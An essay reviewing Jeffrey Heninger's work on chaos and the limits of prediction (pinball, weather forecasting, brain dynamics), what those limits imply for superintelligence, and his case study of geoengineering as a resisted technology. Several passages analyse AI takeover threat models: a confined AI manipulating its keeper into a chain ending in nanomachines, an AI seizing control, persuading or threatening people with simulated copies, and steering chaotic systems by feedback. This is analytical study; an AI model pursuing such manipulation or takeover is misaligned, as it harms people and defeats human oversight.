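# Jeffrey Heninger on chaos, the limits of prediction, and technologies that societies held back

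## Heninger's work and the pinball calculation

Jeffrey Heninger is a researcher who has written for the online forum LessWrong and for AI Impacts, a group that publishes work on how artificial intelligence may develop. Between about 2022 and 2024 he worked on two questions. The first was whether there are things that no intelligence could predict. The second was whether societies can turn down a technology that would be valuable to them, which he studied through cases such as geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials. The first question bears on how much a very capable AI could do, and the second on whether people could refrain from building one.

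*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Heninger and Aysja Johnson, is the introduction to the work on prediction. It defines a superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson chose this generous definition because any limit on such a mind also limits every lesser one. Headroom is the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. People often assume that a superintelligence would have ample headroom over humans at almost everything, but tic-tac-toe offers almost none, because people already play it almost perfectly. Heninger and Johnson looked instead for tasks so hard that extra intelligence soon stops helping, which means they have a low skill ceiling. They looked for ceilings in prediction because a superintelligence should have an unusually large advantage there, larger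 than in dexterity, for example, so a limit would be more surprising.

### Laplace's intelligence and the trouble with approximation

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a famous early version of the assumption that foresight has no limits. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could analyse it all. Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such a mind, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past.

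Laplace's intelligence needs exact knowledge, which nobody has. Approximate knowledge is enough for most purposes. For example, an astronomer who has a planet's position slightly wrong tonight will still have it only slightly wrong next month. In a chaotic system, a small error grows into a large one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes chaotic systems as deterministic, nonlinear and aperiodic, with a sensitive dependence on how they start. Deterministic means that each state has exactly one possible future. In a nonlinear system effects are not proportional to causes, and aperiodic motion never repeats itself. Sensitive dependence means that two almost identical starting states drift apart, and in chaos the gap between them grows exponentially:

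gap at time t ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, and it is positive in a chaotic system. The Lyapunov time is the time a small gap takes to grow by some fixed factor, such as two. The gap stops growing once it is about as large as the system allows, and by then the forecast no longer tracks the system. Even then, the motion is still fully determined. Early in the twentieth century, Henri Poincaré pointed out that an error of a tenth of a degree could spoil a forecast of where a cyclone would strike. Sustained study began only after 1963, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity in a simple model of convection.

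*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the standard formula for how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted as T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε), where ε is the error in the starting measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster will tolerate and C is a constant. Because the starting error is inside a logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time to the forecast. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. More thought cannot replace better measurement, because the forecaster lacks information about the present. No mind could obtain some of this information, since heat and quantum effects add randomness at very small scales and chaos then magnifies it.

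### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

Heninger and Johnson use weather as an everyday example. They wrote in 2023 that forecasts work fairly well for a few days, but after about 10 days the simulations become useless, worse than a guess from the historical climate of the place. A single simulation can do worse than this kind of guess, which meteorologists call climatology, because once its errors have stopped growing, it amounts to a random day for the season. The mean squared difference between two random days is twice that between one random day and the average.

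A limit of 10 days is too short for the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learning forecasts in 2025 with a system called AIFS. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. The gain in time is modest. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that machine learning is ahead by about a third of a day.

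*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tests Heninger's statement more directly, by comparing climatology with forecasts of heat extremes made 10 to 15 days ahead. In 36 combinations of event and lead time, AIFS never scored worse than climatology. Heat extremes are an easy test, though, because climatology is sure to do poorly when the weather is far from normal. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) gives a more general figure for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that sample the range of possible outcomes. Their advantage over climatology lasts about two to three weeks for daily values at single points, and three to four weeks for averages over longer periods and larger areas. Skill drops quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. So Heninger and Johnson's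 10 days falls near the end of the period in which forecasters can follow individual storms, and forecasts keep some useful skill beyond it.

It is less clear whether the limit of roughly two weeks comes from the atmosphere itself or only from present methods. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged it in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, traced the errors back through the model, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to that weather. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of the forecasts, which they optimised over a longer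 window, some skill lasted to 33 days.

No forecaster could do this in real time, because the method requires knowing the later weather in advance. GraphCast is also still chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim started it from two slightly different states, the gap between them doubled about once a day. Their result is that there is a starting state, close to the measured one, that leads to a good forecast a month out.

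Even so, the result is weaker than it first looked. When Vonich and Hakim gave their adjusted starting states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error reduction peaked at 21%, on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they kept the original starting state and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead. This reduced ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. Because either correction removes most of the error, the improvement doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the error. Some of the improvement may also be overfitting to one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are uncertain whether their 30-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit.

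Machine-learning models may be poorly suited to finding that limit. Many meteorologists think that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster the smaller they are, because they begin in fast processes such as convection and spread upwards to whole weather systems. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models are chaotic but lack this extra-fast early growth, which they attribute to training data that lacks the small, fast scales. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days. The version that steps one hour at a time has error growth closer to what is expected, but stays skilful for only 2.0 days. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that newer probabilistic models also have trouble reproducing the rapid early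 growth. If those meteorologists are right, the atmosphere is even harder to predict than Heninger's argument requires. Each further digit of precision would extend the forecast by less than the digit before, and even a nearly perfect measurement would allow useful forecasts for only a finite number of days.

### Three disks and a ball

The atmosphere is too complicated to calculate by hand, so Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses a system simple enough for school geometry. He keeps only the three round bumpers near the top of a pinball table and treats them as perfect disks of radius R at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so it travels between disks in straight lines at constant speed. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks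 for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk slightly off centre. The impact parameter, b, is the distance between the ball's line of travel and a parallel line through the centre of the disk. If θ is the angle between that line of travel and the radius drawn to the point of contact, then

b = R sin θ

The ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so its path turns through 180° − 2θ.

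Now send a second ball along a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disk at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, and the first formula gives the relation between the two small quantities: db = R cos θ dθ. Because the turn depends on 2θ, the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They must then cover a distance of at least L before the next disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

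new gap ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Every bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, and N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R)^N.

Heninger uses R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. A starting error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two balls hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it.

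The same formula can be used to work out how precisely a player must know the ball's starting position to predict a given number of bounces. A player who knows it to a millimetre can predict about 2 bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. Knowing it to a micrometre extends this to about 6 bounces, and knowing it to an atom's width to about 12. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision adds a little over four bounces. These figures assume a single launch with no correction afterwards, so a player who could nudge the ball on its way would face a different problem. Professionals mostly keep the ball out of this part of the table.

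Two of Heninger's simplifications affect the number of predictable bounces in opposite directions. He leaves out the gap that the two paths already have as they leave the disk, and including it raises the minimum growth factor from 5 to 6. He also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm across, so its centre has only 2.3 cm of gap to cross and in effect bounces off disks of radius 3.35 cm. With both corrections, and allowing for the spread that the paths carry over from earlier bounces, the error still grows exponentially. On the path where it grows most slowly, it roughly triples at each bounce, so atomic precision is enough to predict about 17 bounces.

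### An atom's width and the quantum limit

Heninger argues that no intelligence, whatever its equipment, could predict the ball's motion beyond about 12 bounces. He bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In his view, preparing the ball's position more precisely than the diameter of an atom would make its velocity so uncertain that the motion would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. A short calculation shows that this is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball.

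The uncertainty principle states that the uncertainty in an object's position times the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy object can have a very well-defined position and velocity at the same time. A steel pinball weighs about 80 g. If the position of its centre of mass is uncertain by an atom's width, the minimum uncertainty in its velocity is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the ball crosses the 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second. In that time, the uncertainty in velocity changes its position by about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m, which is negligible even compared with the width of an atom.

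The ball could therefore be aimed far more precisely before the trade-off matters. The best compromise is where the error in position equals the drift that the error in velocity causes over one gap, which for this ball is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m. With Heninger's point-like ball and factor of 5, an error that small takes about 22 bounces to reach 2 cm, so quantum mechanics does impose a limit, but ten bounces later than he estimated.

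His appendix on quantum pinball needs the same correction. It replaces the ball with a wave packet, a small bundle of waves that describes where the ball is likely to be. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path from disk to disk, while its width grows at the rate given by the classical Lyapunov exponent. Heninger writes that the packet is several centimetres wide after 12 collisions and covers the whole machine after one or two more. An observer can't then use the calculation to predict where the ball will turn up. That depends on how the wave function collapses or, in the many-worlds interpretation, on which branch the observer ends up in, and Heninger doubts that even a superintelligence could predict this. His account of how the packet spreads is sound, but the figure of 12 assumes that the packet starts an atom wide, and the packet for an 80 g ball can start more than ten million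 times narrower.

In practice, heat limits prediction long before quantum mechanics does. A ball in thermal equilibrium with a launcher at room temperature has a random velocity of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. Over one gap this shifts the ball by roughly a tenth of an atom's width, enough to bring the limit back to about 13 bounces. The disks add more uncertainty, because the edge of a real disk is a rough layer of vibrating atoms, not a perfect circle. An engineer who cooled the table and mapped every bump would be able to predict a few more bounces. Twelve is therefore about right as a practical figure for this idealised table, but it is not a law of physics. The exponential growth that makes the limit so low does not depend on the exact number.

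### What stays predictable

Heninger and Johnson point out that in fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable even when the particular course of events is not. Nobody can predict where one pinball will be after 30 bounces, but if someone launches many balls with slightly different aims, the share still among the disks soon falls by a nearly constant fraction at each bounce. The geometry of the table determines that fraction. Climate relates to weather in much the same way as these statistics relate to the path of a single ball. Where the statistics are steady, a scientist can also build a coarse-grained model, which replaces the fine detail with averages and still gets the larger behaviour right.

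Forecasters have begun to design models around this limit. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) address forecasts from two weeks to two months ahead, a range where AI models that do well at short range deteriorate. They argue that it is wasteful for such models to forecast fine details that nobody can predict so far ahead, so they built one that forecasts only the slowly varying components. It roughly matches ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six.

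Heninger and Johnson add that it is relatively easy to imitate the general character of the original motion. This has proved harder for the atmosphere. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and sorted the failures into those that blew up, those that drifted and those that lost the seasonal cycle. The models that remained stable generated their own distinct weather, which depended on the starting state.

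In some systems even the statistics are unpredictable. Chaos is non-stationary when the statistical pattern changes unpredictably over time, as it would on a pinball table whose bumpers moved chaotically from one ball to the next. A long record of past games would then be a poor guide to future ones. Chaos is multistable when the same system can fall into different kinds of motion depending on how it starts. If a table had two separate clusters of bumpers, each able to trap the ball, the averages for one cluster would not help predict the motion of a ball caught in the other, and a tiny difference at launch might determine which cluster trapped it. Heninger and Johnson note that some regularities can survive even here, such as the way a turbulent fluid's energy is spread across large and small eddies. They allow that a superintelligence might find similar patterns that people have missed,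 though it could not recover the detail that the chaos has erased.

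## Whether unpredictability limits what a superintelligence can do

A limit on forecasting matters for AI risk only if it also limits what an AI can do. Heninger and Johnson link the two through planning, because an agent has to predict the consequences of each choice to act skilfully. Where nobody can make such predictions, extra intelligence soon stops helping, so a superintelligence would have little room to outperform people.

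*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares tic-tac-toe, which leaves almost no room to play better than humans do, with chess and pinball. Chess leaves plenty of room, and the best computer has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. Heninger and Johnson think an AI could beat a person at pinball only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

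If an AI tried to take control from humanity, the outcome would depend partly on how many of the important skills are limited by chaos, as pinball is. People who were already near that limit, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, would have a better chance of resisting. The easiest scenario for Heninger and Johnson to rebut is one they know only by word of mouth. A confined AI says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in factories building lethal nanomachines. No mind could plan such a chain, because chaos would make the next step unpredictable at some point. Heninger and Johnson accept that few people worry about AI because of this story.

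The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a stronger conclusion in 2022. They argued that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, and cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. In their view, humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely. Chaos reduces the benefit of each increase in intelligence, but good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find, and a more intelligent agent would still find better ones. The Swedish pattern could also arise if chief executives need charisma and there is some trade-off between charisma and intelligence.

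Heninger and Johnson qualify their argument in several ways. Many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. Engineers can also sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern a system follows, so only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

### Steering without long forecasts

The possibility of control weakens the argument more than these cautions suggest. In the pinball post, Heninger wrote that "if you cannot predict what will happen, you cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. But he also describes professional players who have such a strategy. They catch the ball with the flippers, then shoot it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. His calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch, so it doesn't limit the score of a player who keeps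 touching it.

A little algebra shows how much difference the touching makes. Suppose a device can nudge the ball at every bounce. Let xₙ be the ball's distance from its intended path at bounce n, k the factor by which each bounce multiplies that distance, and uₙ the effect of the nudge. Then, for small distances,

xₙ₊₁ = k xₙ + uₙ

If the device measures xₙ with an error of at most ε and sets uₙ to cancel k times the measured value, the distance at the next bounce is at most kε, no matter how many bounces came before. With Heninger's factor of 5, a device that measures to within a millimetre keeps the ball within 5 mm of its path. To forecast 100 bounces from a single launch, a player would have to know the starting position to about 10⁻⁷² m, which is physically impossible.

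Fusion experiments rely on this kind of feedback. The plasma is turbulent and nobody can forecast its eddies, but control systems measure its position and shape and adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

Some unstable systems can be controlled without measuring them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments like Heninger's, gives the example of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It can swing chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright. The calculation is simpler for a single pendulum, which stays upright if its pivot shakes up and down with a top speed greater than √(2gl), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the pendulum's length. For a 20 cm pendulum, this is about 2 metres per second. A pivot that moves 1 cm either way reaches that speed at about 32 shakes a second.

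The mathematician John von Neumann expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones, according to a paraphrase by the physicist Freeman Dyson that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. Sensitivity to small changes ruins a forecast, but it also means that a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

An agent can also get the result it wants without playing the game as designed. *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to convince someone else that a player got a high score. Without predicting the ball's path, the player could hire a professional, move the ball with magnets, or bribe the machine's owner to edit the score table.

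An AI also doesn't have to reach the physical limit to have an advantage over people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues this for computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they get larger. Computers play chess and Go better than any human, even though both games soon become intractable as they get larger. Some writers had argued that AI would stay weak because many important problems are hard in this way. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours. Chaos similarly limits both people and AI, but one can still predict better than the other. A general who can forecast the weather two days further ahead than the enemy has an advantage, even if neither can forecast a month ahead.

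*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument proves too much, because if chaos is common and plans need predictions, humans should not be able to achieve much either. A defender could reply that humans have already found nearly all of the world's predictable structure, leaving little for a superintelligence to exploit. But that would mean human science and technology are also close to their end, which few people expect. The defender would also have to show that there is no way around the chaotic systems. The objection counts against treating Heninger and Johnson's result as a reason to expect a weak superintelligence, but it does not refute them, since they accept that many tasks leave ample room for improvement and never claim that superintelligence is impossible.

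Control does require continued contact with the system, which forecasting does not. A device that lost sight of the pinball for a dozen bounces could not predict where it would be. The story about the tone of voice fails because an AI that could only send a single message would face the limit that Heninger describes. An AI that could watch the results and respond would avoid that limit, provided that it could act quickly enough and that nobody was working against it.

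### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the human brain prevents control as well as prediction. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), they give two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. Corrections must arrive faster than the Lyapunov time, and the controller must be able to send signals of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies. They argue that if chaos amplified the random motion of atoms in the brain until it affected behaviour, a controller would have to make atomic-scale corrections inside the skull.

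The argument depends on small disturbances being amplified at every scale from atoms to behaviour. If the brain were not chaotic at some scale in between, such as the firing of neurons, disturbances from smaller scales would average out there. The remaining uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings, which someone else might be able to control.

The experiments show that nervous tissue can be chaotic, but they do not establish this unbroken chain. Most date from the 1980s and 1990s, and Heninger and Johnson largely follow a 2003 review by Henri Korn and Philippe Faure. One of the clearest results comes from the retinas of humans and larval tiger salamanders under a flashing light:

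| Flashes per second | Response of the retina |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | The same after every flash |
| 9 to 12 | Repeats every two flashes |
| 12 to 15 | Repeats every four flashes |
| Above 15 | Chaotic |

Above 9 flashes a second, the retina cannot finish responding to one flash before the next, so alternate responses differ, which doubles the period of the response. Repeated period doubling is a well-known route to chaos in many physical systems. In the retina, a modest change in the flash rate is enough to turn a regular response into a chaotic one.

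Rabbits show the opposite change. The neurons of the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, normally fire chaotically. When a rabbit smells something it has learned to recognize, the firing becomes periodic, with a different rhythm for each smell. Heninger and Johnson suggest that the chaos works as a form of memory from which the animal can quickly retrieve any of many stored patterns. An ordinary smell can thus control chaotic neurons from outside, making their firing regular without any correction at the scale of atoms.

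Other recordings show how fast uncertainty grows. In a group of neurons from the guinea pig's inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. During epileptic seizures in humans, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An uncertainty of one part in a billion needs about 30 doublings to grow as large as the system allows. That takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 9 to 15 seconds at the seizure rate.

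AI Impacts states that even the most accurate copy physically possible would match the original brain's chaotic behaviour for no more than a second. This does not follow from a Lyapunov time of less than a second, because a forecast can last for many doublings of its error if it starts out accurate enough. The limit is under a second using the guinea pig figure, but could be longer using the seizure figure. Either way, a detailed forecast of chaotic brain activity would fail within seconds or minutes, so it could not be used to plan someone's week.

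Researchers disagree about whether the healthy brain as a whole is chaotic. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity using electrodes on the head, each of which picks up signals from millions of neurons. Some researchers have found signs of chaos in normal EEG readings, but others have shown that certain kinds of noise produce similar signals. If normal readings are chaotic, the chaos involves so many variables that it is hard to identify. Seizures are easier to analyse because brain activity becomes much simpler during them.

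Heninger and Johnson's best example at the smallest scale is the European robin, which appears to sense the Earth's magnetic field through pairs of electrons in its retina. The electrons' spins (a quantum property) respond to the field. A weak magnetic field oscillating at the right frequency disorients the birds. The spins must keep their quantum state for at least 100 microseconds, longer than the best artificial systems do in similarly warm and wet conditions. Heninger also wrote about this in a post called *Whole Bird Emulation Requires Quantum Mechanics*.

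The robin's compass shows that a quantum effect can influence an animal's behaviour, but it is poor evidence that such effects make behaviour unpredictable. A compass is useful only if it gives the same reading in the same place, so the bird must average over many electron pairs. An ordinary computer can also simulate a few spins with the equations of quantum mechanics. Heninger and Johnson say they know of no evidence for a similar process in the human brain.

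Heninger and Johnson are also too strict in demanding atomic-scale corrections. In the pinball example, heat adds a tiny random error at each bounce, and the device removes it later with a nudge of a few millimetres. A controller can let a disturbance grow until it is measurable, as long as it acts before the disturbance is too large to correct. In a brain, the greater difficulty is the number of corrections. A pinball on a flat table can stray from its path in only a few ways, but a network of billions of neurons may diverge in a vast number of independent ways, and complete control would require correcting all of them. For that reason, more than the size of the corrections, Heninger and Johnson are probably right that nobody could control a brain completely.

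### Copying a particular person

Heninger and Johnson draw three conclusions from chaos in the brain. The best supported is that nobody could use whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave as the brain would, to predict exactly what a particular person will do.

To build an emulation, engineers would have to choose a scale below which they replace detail with averages. A model of individual neurons would be enough if each neuron responded predictably to its inputs. If neurons are chaotic in ways that affect behaviour, the model may have to include their proteins, and if the proteins amplify smaller disturbances, it may have to include atoms. More detailed models need far more computing power. AI Impacts cites estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a model based on synapses, the junctions between neurons, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random motion of molecules.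 In an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, most experts put the requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

Even the most detailed model of a brain would diverge from the original, because it could not reproduce the random motion of the original's molecules. But the original brain would also behave differently if it could go through the same morning twice with different molecular noise. An emulation might make different choices from the person on a given day and still have the person's memories, habits and temperament. Its builders would need to match the statistics of the noise but would not need to reproduce the path of each molecule.

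Heninger and Johnson doubt that this would always work, because the statistics may themselves change chaotically. The stability of human character is some evidence against their view. People stay recognisably themselves for decades despite constant random disturbances to their neurons, so the brain must keep much of its larger-scale behaviour steady, although nobody has shown that a simulation could do the same.

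Heninger and Johnson also point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known all the connections between them since 1986, but by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. This failure is weak evidence that chaos limits simulation, because they attribute it partly to a lack of funding, and a wiring diagram does not record how strongly each neuron affects the others.

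### Manipulation without simulation

Second, Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate than some writers fear. With an accurate emulation of someone, it could try thousands of messages on the copy and send the original the one that worked best, but it could not do this without an emulation. They also think that adversarial attacks on people, meaning images or texts designed to trigger a precise response, are less likely to work if the response is inherently unpredictable.

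This rules out one method of manipulation, but human manipulators have never needed it. Fraudsters, advertisers and cult leaders use rules of thumb that work on many people, and they adjust to how each person reacts. This is the same kind of feedback control that keeps a pinball on its path. It can work at the pace of a conversation because trust and belief change far more slowly than neurons fire. A fraudster who writes to a million people also doesn't need to know which of them will reply, as long as a fairly steady fraction does.

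Heninger and Johnson accept part of this. They think the best available predictions of human behaviour come from empathy, in which people use their own brains as rough models of other people's, and that better rules of thumb may exist. They find it plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low, and suggest testing this by looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, which they had not done. Such cases would be evidence of what human manipulators can do, but not of how much better a manipulator with far more practice and data could become. Chaos does not settle that question, because persuasion depends on the predictable parts of human behaviour.

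Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to a threat involving simulations. A superintelligence might tell someone that it is simulating many copies of them in the same situation, and will torture the copies unless they all obey. The person might give in because they cannot tell whether they are the original. Heninger and Johnson reply that the threat depends on copies good enough to be mistaken for the original. Chaos is a weak defence here, because a copy could believe it was the original without predicting what the original would do next.

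Chaos is a more serious obstacle to acausal trade, in which two agents who cannot communicate each cooperate because they predict that the other will. The trade requires accurate predictions, so it is impossible where chaos determines the other agent's decision. Agents could still follow general norms that do not require a detailed model of one another.

### Whether chaos makes general AI harder to build

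The third conclusion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. People often treat whole brain emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, because a complete working model of a brain should be able to do whatever the brain does. Heninger and Johnson reason that if emulation is much harder than people thought, AGI is more likely to be extremely hard too. They also think it plausible that some human abilities depend on the amplification of atomic-scale randomness, in which case an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce them. They argue that chaos appears in so many parts of the nervous system that it probably has a use, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it.

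Chaos may well be useful to the brain without being hard to replace. The simplest use that AI Impacts suggests is generating random numbers when an animal benefits from being unpredictable, such as when escaping a predator. A computer can get random numbers from a cheap physical device. AI Impacts also suggests that chaos stores memories and helps animals respond quickly to new circumstances, which would take more than random numbers. But computers can run chaotic equations, as Lorenz's did in the 1960s. They cannot follow the exact path of a particular natural system for long, but a machine that used chaos for memory would only need the right kind of chaos. An ordinary computer would be incapable of some human ability only if the brain used quantum effects as more than a source of randomness, and in a way too complex to simulate. Heninger and Johnson cite no experiment showing that it does.

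The argument from the upper bound is also weak, because a higher bound makes AGI look harder only to someone who was relying on emulation as the way to build it, or as the main evidence that it is possible. Developers built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, without emulating any brain. These systems solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Heninger and Johnson conceded in 2023 that an AI could transform the world without being able to do everything a human can.

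## Three technologies that societies held back

Heninger's second question was whether people can turn down a technology that would benefit them. He did this work for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but declined to pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This definition excludes companies that drop unprofitable products and governments that avoid a technology out of fear for their own safety.

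The project examined when ethical concerns, or dangers to other people, can outweigh a large incentive. It was meant to help forecast how attitudes might affect the development of AI. Heninger finished three case studies in early 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that the group had not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and nuclear explosives in construction.

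### Geoengineering

In the geoengineering instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger studied stratospheric aerosol injection, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Volcanoes already do this. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5 °C cooler on average the following year. Particles stay there for a year or two, compared with about a week lower down, so a fairly small amount has a large effect.

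Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit, mostly from avoided climate damage, at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Lower solar power output and possibly poorer crop growth would cost the world up to about $100 billion a year more. No single actor would receive the whole benefit, so he also estimated what particular actors would gain. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit and could perhaps afford the project, but they would risk a backlash in important markets. The most likely candidate is a large country, which he estimates would gain around $10 billion a year, after costs, compared with its existing climate policies.

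This national figure matters most for deciding whether anyone was really tempted, but it is uncertain. Heninger puts it at about $10 billion in one place and at least tens of billions in another. Higher costs could wipe out the smaller figure. In 2006, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen estimated that just replacing the cooling the world would lose by cleaning up its air pollution would cost $25–50 billion a year. At his prices, offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost roughly $65–130 billion a year. Crutzen assumed balloons and artillery, while later estimates assume cheaper high-altitude aircraft, so Heninger's range may still be right. But *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (Hack, McNeill and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that real projects would be as easy as the proposals assume.

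Heninger also states that the risks, which include shifts in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, are much smaller than the risks of letting climate change continue. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation that large countries hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Tang and Kemp (2024) warn in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that unforeseen consequences could be dramatic. The value in the trillions therefore depends on the technology working as its supporters hope.

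#### The taboo and Crutzen's essay

By Heninger's account, opponents held the technology back at three stages: scientific papers, outdoor experiments and actual use. Before 2006 the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers on it appeared each year. That year Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on ozone, published the essay *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* in the journal *Climatic Change*. He wrote that sulphur pollution contributes to more than 500,000 deaths a year but also reflects sunlight, so cleaner air would mean faster warming. He thought that cutting greenhouse gases was by far the better answer but had little hope that governments would do it. Research on sulphur injections, he wrote, "should not be tabooed", and it should start with computer models and move on to small atmospheric tests if the models looked promising.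 By 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing.

Commentators disagree about how much of this was Crutzen's doing. SRM360's *Different Takes*, a set of short essays marking the paper's twentieth anniversary, includes one by Govindasamy Bala, who had modelled the idea before 2006. Bala remembers the taboo and credits Crutzen with ending it abruptly. The political scientist Ina Möller notes that advisers to the US president had discussed reflecting sunlight as early as 1965, and that by 2003–2004 American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were organising workshops and reports on geoengineering. She thinks these activities probably mattered at least as much as the essay, and that Crutzen's prestige made him the ideal figurehead. Her examples suggest that the taboo was stronger in scientific journals than in government, and that it was already weakening when he wrote.

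#### Why there were no experiments

The new papers did not lead to field tests. AI Impacts counted two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering. They also write the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which do not recommend outdoor experiments, and government funders tend to follow that advice. When someone proposes an experiment, environmental groups campaign against it, and they work with indigenous groups where they can. For example, Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

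Large countries will not use geoengineering until outdoor experiments have measured its effects and risks, but opponents resist those experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe. Showing that would require the experiments. Heninger thinks this loop explains the lack of use better than the two objections most common in papers, that geoengineering would give countries an excuse to keep polluting and that no international body exists to govern it. He replies that countries' efforts to cut emissions already fall short of what a rational actor would do, and that large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

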